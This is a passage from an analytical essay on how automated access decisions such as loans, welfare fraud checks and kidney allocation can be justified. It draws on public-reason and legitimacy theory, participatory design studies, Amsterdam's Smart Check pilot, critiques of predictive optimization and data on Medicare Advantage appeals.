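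Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophers such as John Rawls. People in a free society disagree about religion and morality, so the rules they impose on each other should rest on reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Binns applies this to claims about evidence as well as values. For example, women tend to drive more safely than men, but being a woman may not be the cause. An insurer that relies on the correlation needs to show that people could reasonably accept it as grounds for charging men more.

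The same test limits what applicants can complain about. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring system stops doing so, those tenants can't object to losing that advantage.

One objection is that democratic laws already have to meet this standard, so applying it again to each system is unnecessary. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee every system, and that having to justify a system makes the deployer spell out its goals and limits before any harm occurs.

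Public reason rules out some answers, such as a bar that the bank set to keep out a religious minority. It helps much less with the 80%. Anyone could accept both "defaults are expensive" and "wrongly refusing people harms them" as reasons, but public reason doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Widely shared moral beliefs can also be unjust, so a system could satisfy nearly everyone and still wrong a few people.

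### The right to decide

A person with excellent reasons may still lack the authority to act on them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that power over other people needs more than a good purpose. He argues that those who hold it must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and be the right people to hold it, which is proper authority.

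Lazar starts from the claim that power over others threatens three things democracies value: people's freedom, their equal standing, and their community's control of its own future. A good outcome may outweigh these objections to power, but they are answered only when the right people hold that power and use it properly.

Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately. Those in power therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person they turned down. This argument fits a welfare office or a dominant credit agency better than one bank among many, because Lazar is mainly concerned with power that governs people.

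In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk similarly argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency can both leave people dependent on experts, and that explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power.

By contrast, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" for whether the people under a system believe its power is used rightfully. On this account, a system can work well and still lack legitimacy. Abiri's example is social media companies, which wrote rules for speech, hired professional moderators and set up appeals. Meta also created a court-like Oversight Board. Such procedures can help justify how a company moderates speech, but they don't explain why it should have so much power over speech. Belief is easier to measure than Lazar's kind of legitimacy, but people can be wrong about who deserves their trust.

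### Fair treatment of competing claims

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling approach the question from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as they should. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), they reject two popular targets for alignment: doing what the user intends, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither properly accounts for the need to justify the system's behaviour to people who hold different values.

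Proponents of this view would align systems with principles that come out of a fair process. Different people have claims on how a system behaves, and the process has to treat those claims fairly. The resulting principles can vary with the setting, so a system that sorts loan applications may need different principles from one that gives medical advice.

At the bank, Marta has a claim not to be refused a loan she would repay, savers have a claim to have their money kept safe, and other borrowers have a claim not to pay too much for her risk. Binns would examine the reasons for the bar. Gabriel and Keeling would also ask how the bank arrived at it and whether anyone spoke for the applicants. But somebody has to design that process by deciding who takes part and what they can vote on, and people may disagree about these choices as much as about the bar.

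### A food charity whose stakeholders built the algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most developed attempts to gather values in practice. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Staff had to choose which organisation received each donation. Choosing the nearest saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

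Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations took part. Each participant compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in things like travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software then fitted a model of the participant's priorities to their answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the fitted model, and choose the one that represented them better.

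The models then voted on each donation. Each model ranked the possible recipients and gave the most points to the one at the top, with one point fewer for each place down the list. The system added up the points and recommended the highest scorers to a member of staff, who made the final choice. Participants had also said how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff the most weight, close to half, and donors the least.

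Participants mostly felt that their models represented them. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it would have sent more food to needier places than the staff had, without making the trips longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group who broadly shared the charity's aims, and nobody had to accept a principle they found offensive. The recipients were organisations, so most of the people who ate the food had no model voting for them.

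### Strangers' views on who should get a kidney

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried something similar with kidney exchanges, where the stakes are higher and the public would probably disagree more. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who isn't a match. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, so the software needs a way to choose between them.

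For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), the researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should affect their priority. They chose age, drinking and other health problems from the answers. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in pairs and said which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won |
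|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94% |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56% |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% |
| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% |

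The researchers gave each profile a score s, chosen so that the share of people who prefer profile i to profile j is about sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). The software used the scores only to break ties, so that they wouldn't reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. In simulations, breaking ties this way noticeably changed which kinds of patient got kidneys. The results depended mostly on how the scores ranked the profiles and little on their exact values.

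The healthy young heavy drinker scored about 0.103 and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks scored about 0.070. By the formula, about 60% of people (0.103 / 0.173) would choose the younger patient. But if two sets of swaps differ only in which of these patients gets a kidney, the software will choose the younger one every time, so the preference of the other 40% has no effect.

The participants weren't patients, donors or doctors either, and they saw only a few words about each person. Someone who drinks heavily because of an illness might have wanted to comment on that category, but the survey didn't allow comments.

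Developers of language models have also asked the public for principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and researchers trained a model on the rules that had support across groups of voters. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. Choosing rules this way protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes, but it also leaves out rules that only a minority thinks are important.

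Discussion can record the reasons behind people's views, which a vote leaves out. Amsterdam held ten dialogues with residents and others to find values for its vision on AI, according to Open Research Amsterdam. But someone still has to turn what people said into a threshold or a list of inputs.

### A vote on Marta's bar

Suppose Marta's bank asks 100 customers how much weight, w, it should give to the harm of refusing a good payer. With the earlier figures, w = 0 keeps the bar at 80%, and w = 1 lowers it to 67%.

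| Voters | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | w = 0 | Defaults make loans dearer for everyone |
| 30 | w = 1 | People who are refused turn to lenders who charge more |
| 15 | w = 1 | The model counts payments missed during a hospital stay against people who have recovered |

The 80% bar wins by 55 votes to 45. The bank could try to include the minority by averaging the votes. This gives a w of 0.45 and a bar of 4 / 5.45, or about 73%, so the bank still refuses Marta, who is at 72%.

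The 15 voters thought the model was wrong about people like Marta. They had no real objection to the bar, but they voted to lower it because that was the only option on the ballot that would help. The bank could have met their objection to the model by adding information about illness. Many of the 55 might have agreed, since a better prediction needn't mean more defaults. But the credit committee receives only a number, so the bank would never learn this, and it could now tell Marta that its customers had approved the policy.

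### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most deployers to involve the people its system would affect. Caseworkers there did a first check of every welfare application and could send suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Payments might be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would take over the first check. Officials hoped it would send fewer people to investigators while finding more real errors.

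The city had good reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and an algorithm had played a part. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and, after consultation, age. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, hired Deloitte to advise, and published a description of the system. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, after the system flagged a case, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

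The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. Staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the scheme disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

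The developers responded by cutting the number of variables and removing age, but they did not stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the Council would never have backed the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

In May 2022 the city tested the model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the result depended on the measure the city chose. These are its figures for the original model.

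| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Officials chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. The choice was considered but debatable. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would meet the city's standard exactly. Yet among applicants who needed no investigation, it would flag 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the others. Welfare recipients might have had views on which of these figures mattered, but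 the Council's recorded objections don't mention the measure.

By the city's measure, the first model was biased against people without Dutch nationality and, to a lesser extent, against men. The developers gave some past cases more influence in training and others less, which removed most of the gap by nationality. The change also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups the city hadn't compared. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

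The pilot on real applications ran from April to August 2023. City councillors heard about it only shortly before it was due to start. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Staff then worked through a checklist for each flagged case. The application form mentioned the algorithm and included an opt-out, which nobody used. It is unclear whether the people the model flagged ever learned why.

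The bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. The city's evaluation found that Smart Check detected problem applications better than the old method. Lighthouse disagrees, finding that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse suggests the threshold was too low, because over half the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A low threshold would have been easy to fix, but it wouldn't explain the reversed bias.

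Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Open Research Amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, and the Council did change which variables the model used. There is less reason to credit the Council with the decision to stop, which came 20 months after its advice and was officially made because of bias. De Koning said that earlier, better bias results had allowed the project to continue, so a good result in the pilot might well have kept it going.

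The Council's point about proportionality would still have been valid. If 3% of the 1,582 applications, or about 47, were fraudulent, at least 360 of the 408 people flagged were not committing fraud. Some of them would have made honest mistakes worth correcting, so the city could argue that the checks were justified, but a bias test can't show whether they were.

When the city stopped the project, it also went back to relying on caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, responded to the point about caseworkers by saying that the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and its own distrust of recipients, but the consultation had covered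 neither.

### Does consent beforehand replace a challenge afterwards?

A deployer might argue that people who helped choose a rule, directly or through representatives, shouldn't be able to challenge it later. This is partly right. Marta has less to complain about if she lost a fair vote than if a committee chose the rule without considering her, and a bank can't plan if every applicant can reopen its lending policy.

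The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a vote isn't enough. He thinks people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will, and a majority can do that to a minority as easily as a king can. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), he therefore gives the people two roles. As authors, they influence the rules indirectly by electing those who write them, which helps get their shared interests onto the agenda. As editors, they can challenge particular rules that don't serve those interests. They can send a rule back with a reason, but they can't rewrite it themselves and have no general veto.

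Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) sets out what this second role requires. Decision makers must give reasons that people can dispute, people need a channel for disputing them, and an impartial forum must hear the dispute. Amsterdam met the first requirement fairly well, at least for the system as a whole, and the Council was a channel. But there was no impartial forum, because the city department that wanted Smart Check also decided what to do about the Council's objections.

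The timing in Amsterdam is a reason not to rely on consent. If the Council had said yes in March 2022, it would have agreed before the first bias test, before the developers retrained the model, and more than a year before the pilot produced a bias in the opposite direction. A woman whom the model wrongly flagged in 2023 could fairly object that nobody had agreed to that bias, and she may not even have been on welfare when the Council met.

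The fact that no one opted out is also weak evidence of consent. Some applicants may have approved of the algorithm, but others may have missed the notice, or worried that refusing a fraud check would look suspicious when they urgently needed the money.

A more modest role for consent seems right. If the bank's customers voted for 80% after a proper discussion, a later challenger could be asked to raise something the voters hadn't considered, such as new evidence or an overlooked group. Marta's hospital stay would qualify, but repeating that 80% is too high might not.

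### Consultation for show, missing voices and changing values

Critics of participation say that deployers often consult people after making the important choices, and then use the consultation to make those choices look acceptable. Smart Check partly supports this criticism, because the Council could change the variables but not the decision to go ahead. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, felt that the city council too was "being informed" when it might have been asked to vote. Yet the consultation did change the model and put the objections on record.

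One safeguard is to agree in advance on what would end a project. Amsterdam had done this for bias, and officials stopped the pilot when it failed the test. The city had no such condition for proportionality. It could have agreed with the Council, for example, to end the project if more than a certain share of flagged applicants turned out to have done nothing wrong. The people consulted should also be able to say that the deployer shouldn't automate the decision at all.

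Advisory bodies also depend on the goodwill of those they advise. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The city planned to create a replacement and to consult organisations that represent recipients in the meantime.

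That stopgap is hard to carry out because the people with most to lose are often the hardest to reach. *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022) reported that Amsterdam's audit office had found that the city strikingly often invited organisations to take part instead of residents, and that officials rarely explained why they had left residents out. Joining a council takes time, confidence and usually good Dutch, and someone who has just lost her job may lack all three. Banks have a similar problem, because they can easily survey their customers but have little contact with the people they refused. Paying participants, providing interpreters and recruiting by lottery would help, but any group will still leave out some of the people affected, and a later challenge may be their first chance to speak.

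People's values also change, sometimes quickly. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about kidney patients in repeated sessions over about two weeks. Participants changed their answers on the difficult cases roughly 10% to 18% of the time. A model built from one session would include some passing answers as if they were settled principles.

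Asking several times would reduce the noise, and repeating the whole exercise every few years would catch slower shifts, such as a change in how people view heavy drinking. Circumstances can also change. If bad loans become cheaper to recover and the loss on a default falls from 4 to 3, the bar for w = 0 drops from 80% to 75%. The 80% that customers voted for would then no longer reflect the weights they had in mind, so the bank should record those weights and the reasons for them along with the result.

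## The view that some access decisions should not be automated

Under most of the views so far, a bank may score its applicants, and the disagreement is over what it then owes them. Suppose Marta's bank meets every requirement in these views. It gives her its reasons, lets her test the model, hires independent reviewers, publishes its audits and lets its customers vote on the cutoff score. It can still refuse her because of how other borrowers behaved. Some critics think no procedure can make up for this in certain decisions, either because the predictions are too poor to justify the decisions or because a prediction is the wrong basis for them.

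### Against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument about the quality of the predictions. It argues against systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A model that predicts each college applicant's first-year grades fits this definition, and so does the model at Marta's bank. The definition excludes a rule that admits everyone above a certain test score, because it doesn't use machine learning. It also excludes a model trained to copy admissions officers' past decisions, which doesn't predict the future, and one that ranks high schools, which doesn't assess individuals. A language model told to shortlist "strong candidates" is harder to classify, since it may be imitating human judgments more than predicting anyone's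 performance.

Wang and colleagues think these systems fail to deliver their apparent benefits because of seven flaws that arise from how people build and use them. The systems are attractive because written rules are crude, and human judgment is costly and inconsistent. A model seems to offer accurate, fair and cheap decisions, and to spare policymakers an argument about what the rule should be.

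| Flaw | How it could arise at Marta's bank |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The model predicts default on the standard loan, not whether smaller instalments would help her repay |
| The target differs from what matters | "Repaid within two years" treats someone who pays a month late like someone who never pays |
| The training data doesn't match the people being judged | The bank knows only how people it lent to behaved |
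| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Marta might lose her job after taking the loan |
| Performance differs between groups | The bank can't equalise every kind of error |
| People can't properly contest the result | Marta can't tell whether the model misjudged her |
| People adapt to the system | Applicants take out store cards just to raise their credit scores |

An accurate prediction is not always enough to make a good decision. A model might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving to move to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her enrolled. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. For example, charging a borrower more because she looks risky can make her more likely to default.

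To show the limits of prediction, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. This evidence predates today's models, which may find patterns that earlier ones missed. But if Marta's employer closes next year for reasons nobody can yet foresee, no model could have predicted it from her current records.

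### Why the flaws are hard to fix one at a time

Wang and colleagues accept that developers can address individual flaws but argue that each repair gives up some of what made the system appealing. To learn whether smaller instalments would help people like Marta, the bank would have to try different terms on different borrowers and wait years for the results. To choose between kinds of error, it should consult the people affected, which is slow. A simpler model would be easier to question, but it would also be more like the written rules it was meant to improve on.

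Contestability has a similar cost, because explaining and reviewing decisions takes staff time. Suppose automation saves a bank €20 per application and a proper review costs €200. On 1,000 applications the bank saves €20,000, which is used up if 100 applicants ask for a review. If only 20 ask, the bank keeps €16,000. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how many people appeal, and a bank could protect its savings by making the appeals process hard to find.

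### How the argument fared on eight real systems

To see whether the flaws recur in practice, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and listed 47 possible examples. They then chose eight with serious consequences, covering bail, child protection, hiring, college dropout, lending, suicide prevention, medical risk and life insurance. They looked for each of the seven flaws in each system and found at least some evidence in all 56 combinations. None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest decisions.

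However, the researchers rated the evidence as concrete in only 22 of the 56 cases. In the other 34 it was partial, often because a company had published little, and they relied on similar systems or their own analysis. Upstart, a lending platform that used more than 1,600 pieces of data about each customer, is the closest of the eight to Marta's bank. The evidence against it was concrete for only one flaw, the limits of prediction, and came partly from the company's own warning that its models might not stay accurate in a bad economy. The study didn't systematically compare the eight systems with people making the same decisions, so it can't show that people would do better.

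Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer or deployer should have to justify each one before using it. They offer 27 questions for this purpose. They would demand more justification from a public body than from a private firm, and more when the stakes are high, when people can't go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of granting an opportunity. A system that decides car loans at one of several banks would therefore need less justification than one that decides whether to detain someone before trial. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make a different claim, that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

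The alternatives that Wang and colleagues propose could still use computers. They object to decisions based on predictions about individuals, and most of their objection would not apply to a program that followed a published rule. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American states offered them to broad categories of people, such as older age groups and health workers. People could see roughly when their turn would come and argue about the order. The categories could also reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which ranking people by their predicted risk of death would not do. For scarce places, such as those at a university, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

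### A decision about Marta or about people like her

Improving the model would not address the second objection, that a prediction is the wrong basis for some decisions. Jorgensen points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a risk score measures how often something happened among people in a database who resemble the person being scored. Marta's 72% describes earlier borrowers. More data can change which borrowers the bank compares her with, but the bank will still be judging her by other people's behaviour.

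Jorgensen discusses philosophers who think that people determine their own actions, so treating someone badly because similar people behaved badly fails to respect that person. This objection applies even to a model with 1,600 inputs, which can produce a very personal score. It is strongest in criminal law, where people expect the state to punish them only for what they did. Jorgensen would allow predictive tools in principle, provided that people know which facts count against them and can act to avoid them, and that any unavoidable burdens are fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. By that test, a bank could more easily defend using an applicant's card debt than using the neighbourhood where the applicant grew up.

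*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that every rule is wrong for some people, and that the decision maker usually can't tell in advance who they are. More information about Marta could help, but it can't remove uncertainty about the future. In the paper's most extreme example, someone must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will one day commit murder. No amount of data about the baby would justify confinement. The more harm a decision could do, the surer the decision maker should be that the rule suits the person it is applied to.

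Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decision-making often gives more weight to facts that are easy to count, which changes the decision itself.

However, loan officers also generalise. An officer who disregards the payments Marta missed in hospital relies on a belief about how people behave after they recover. Technology has also weakened part of the argument. Cen and Raghavan observed in 2022 that most models can't use facts outside their fixed inputs, but a language model can now process a letter about a hospital stay. Those who still want a human judge have to explain what the human adds.

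### What this means for an applicant at 72%

Most people with Marta's score would have repaid, so the "exceptions" to the bank's refusal are the majority. If Marta would lose her job without a car, the bank can hardly say it is confident enough that refusing suits her case. It needs much less confidence to refuse her a loan for a bigger television. The bank can answer that it also has to consider how a default would harm her.

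If a loan officer replaced the model and interviewed Marta, he would still have to decide how much risk is too much, even if he never put a number on it. He might approve her because he believes what she says about her illness, or refuse her because he dislikes her. She could also no longer point to the 80% cutoff and ask who chose it.

### The case for a well-calibrated machine

Defenders of automation think critics compare real machines with idealised people. Human decisions can be just as opaque, which is the basis of the double-standard objection to explanations, and they vary from one decision maker to the next. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of American federal judges, who gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that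 racial disparities grew as well.

Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. On accuracy, he thinks machines often make fewer mistakes overall than people. Dignity doesn't clearly favour human decisions either, because a hurried official who dislikes an applicant can humiliate her in a way that a program doesn't.

The chance to explain oneself seems a better reason not to automate some decisions. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a fair comparison must include everyone who would use a right to human review. People with money or education may be more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and reviewers may introduce new errors.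 Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who successfully contest low grades that their children deserved.

Huq would therefore give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. They could enforce this right in court, and it would also protect due process, privacy and equality. For Taylor, the main question would be whether the system was good enough, and fixing it would help others too. Huq's argument concerns governments, but a similar right could apply to banks.

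Such a right would help Marta if, say, 85% of borrowers with a score of 72% repaid. She could show that the model was badly calibrated, and correcting it would raise her score above the 80% threshold. But if the 72% is accurate, she has already had a well-calibrated prediction, and the right gives her no grounds to challenge the threshold.

Huq also thinks machines shouldn't make decisions when there is nothing suitable to predict. If no good measure tracks job performance, for example, employers should stop using machines to evaluate it. He also thinks machines shouldn't make decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgments. A bank's choice of 80% involves such a judgment, even if applying the number afterwards does not.

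### How people and machines compare

Some of the best evidence for automating decisions comes from lending. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams describe an experiment in which a car-loan company randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. They also had higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers. The algorithm did better by the lender's standards, but the experiment can't show whether those standards were fair.

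*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter, and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so the result supports automating the interview more than it supports automating the decision.

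In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) complains that automated assessments demean candidates by making them perform for a robot. The experiment also complicates this complaint, because 78% of applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI. But an interview about the job differs from some of the tools Narayanan criticises, such as a game that measures how long candidates wait before popping a virtual balloon. One video tool he describes gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of whether such tools predict job performance.

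In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of possible child maltreatment, people did better than the tool on one measure, the gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases are investigated. Wang and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that this gap was 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions and would have been 20 points based on the scores alone. In Amsterdam, caseworkers and the welfare model were both biased. The better choice seems to depend on the task, the tool and what the deployer counts as success, so neither side can rely on a general claim that people or machines decide better.

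### Where the law already draws a line

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting, unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are that such scores can exclude groups and violate dignity, equality and justice.

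The bank's refusal to give Marta a loan would probably be lawful under this rule. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover ordinary credit scoring that uses relevant financial information. If the bank marked her down for arguing with her neighbours, it could be breaking the law, no matter how well such arguments predicted default.

The same article of the Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The preamble's reasoning is very close to the argument from individual judgment. It says people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and it lists "level of debt" among the characteristics that aren't enough for such a prediction. The EU still lets banks use debt to predict repayment, presumably because debt bears directly on repaying a loan and a refusal doesn't accuse anyone of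 a crime.

American courts have also limited the use of fixed rules and risk scores in criminal sentencing. Cen and Raghavan discuss *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a punishment so serious and irrevocable requires "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender". The case didn't involve a computer, so the Court was objecting to applying any rule without considering the person. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

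California applies a similar idea to health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed health professional may decide to refuse coverage for care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI tools to assist, but the tools must use information about the patient's own circumstances, not only data about groups. The GDPR's default prohibition in Article 22 is broader, but its exceptions allow many automated decisions as long as people can contest them.

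### Tests that both sides could accept

Critics and defenders of automation agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both could use these questions to sort decisions:

- **Can the deployer measure what matters?** Huq and Wang and colleagues both object to predicting a poor stand-in. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly propose asking whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data suitable before anyone builds the model.
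- **Does the model beat the realistic alternatives?** The deployer should test it against both trained staff and a simple written rule, on the kind of people it will judge. The test should count wrongful refusals as well as profit.
- **Does the decision require a moral judgment about the person?** If it concerns blame or what someone deserves, a person should make it.
- **How bad would a mistake be, and could the person go elsewhere?** A small loan in a competitive market can tolerate more error than the loss of a home.
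- **Can the deployer afford proper challenges?** If reviews would make the system too expensive to run, its apparent savings depend on people not using them.

A personality game for call centre applicants fails the first question unless its vendor can show that it predicts performance. Sentencing fails the third question, while a small consumer loan could pass all five. A person would need to decide whether to remove a child from her family even if a model predicted harm better than social workers do, because the decision also involves judging the parents and can't easily be undone.

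The two sides would still disagree when nobody has run the tests. Wang and colleagues would keep the system out of use until the deployer produced the evidence. A defender of automation could object that waiting can also harm people, because the people or rules already making the decisions may be worse than the system. Marta's bank could find out fairly cheaply whether its loan officers do worse than the model by having both assess the same applicants independently, then lending to a random sample of those on whom they disagreed.

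## Whether people use appeals and whether reviewers correct mistakes

Those who want to give Marta a right of review assume she would use it and the reviewer would spot a mistake. If most people who are wrongly refused access go on to appeal and win, individual rights can deal with errors in single cases, and audits are needed mainly to check for patterns across cases and to examine the rules themselves. If few do, most mistakes go uncorrected, and the case for outside checks on these systems is much stronger.

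Records of real appeals show how often people challenge refusals and how often they succeed. Experiments can isolate what makes people feel fairly treated, or what makes a reviewer follow a score, but they mostly use volunteers and invented cases.

### How often people appeal in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has unusually good records. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, covered 33 million people in 2024. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before the patient gets it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7%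 of the appealed refusals. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while more than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

Appeal and reversal rates differ a great deal between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed refusals, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

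The first figures for 2025 look lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not reflect a real change, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and gives more weight to insurers with more members. The new reporting rules also don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so these reports don't show whether more people are appealing.

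One possible reason for the gap between the three markets is that only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer after the insurer has refused it twice. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that knowing an outsider will review their refusals makes insurers check them more carefully.

The highest reversal rate is for admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term care to people leaving hospital. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals.

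### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

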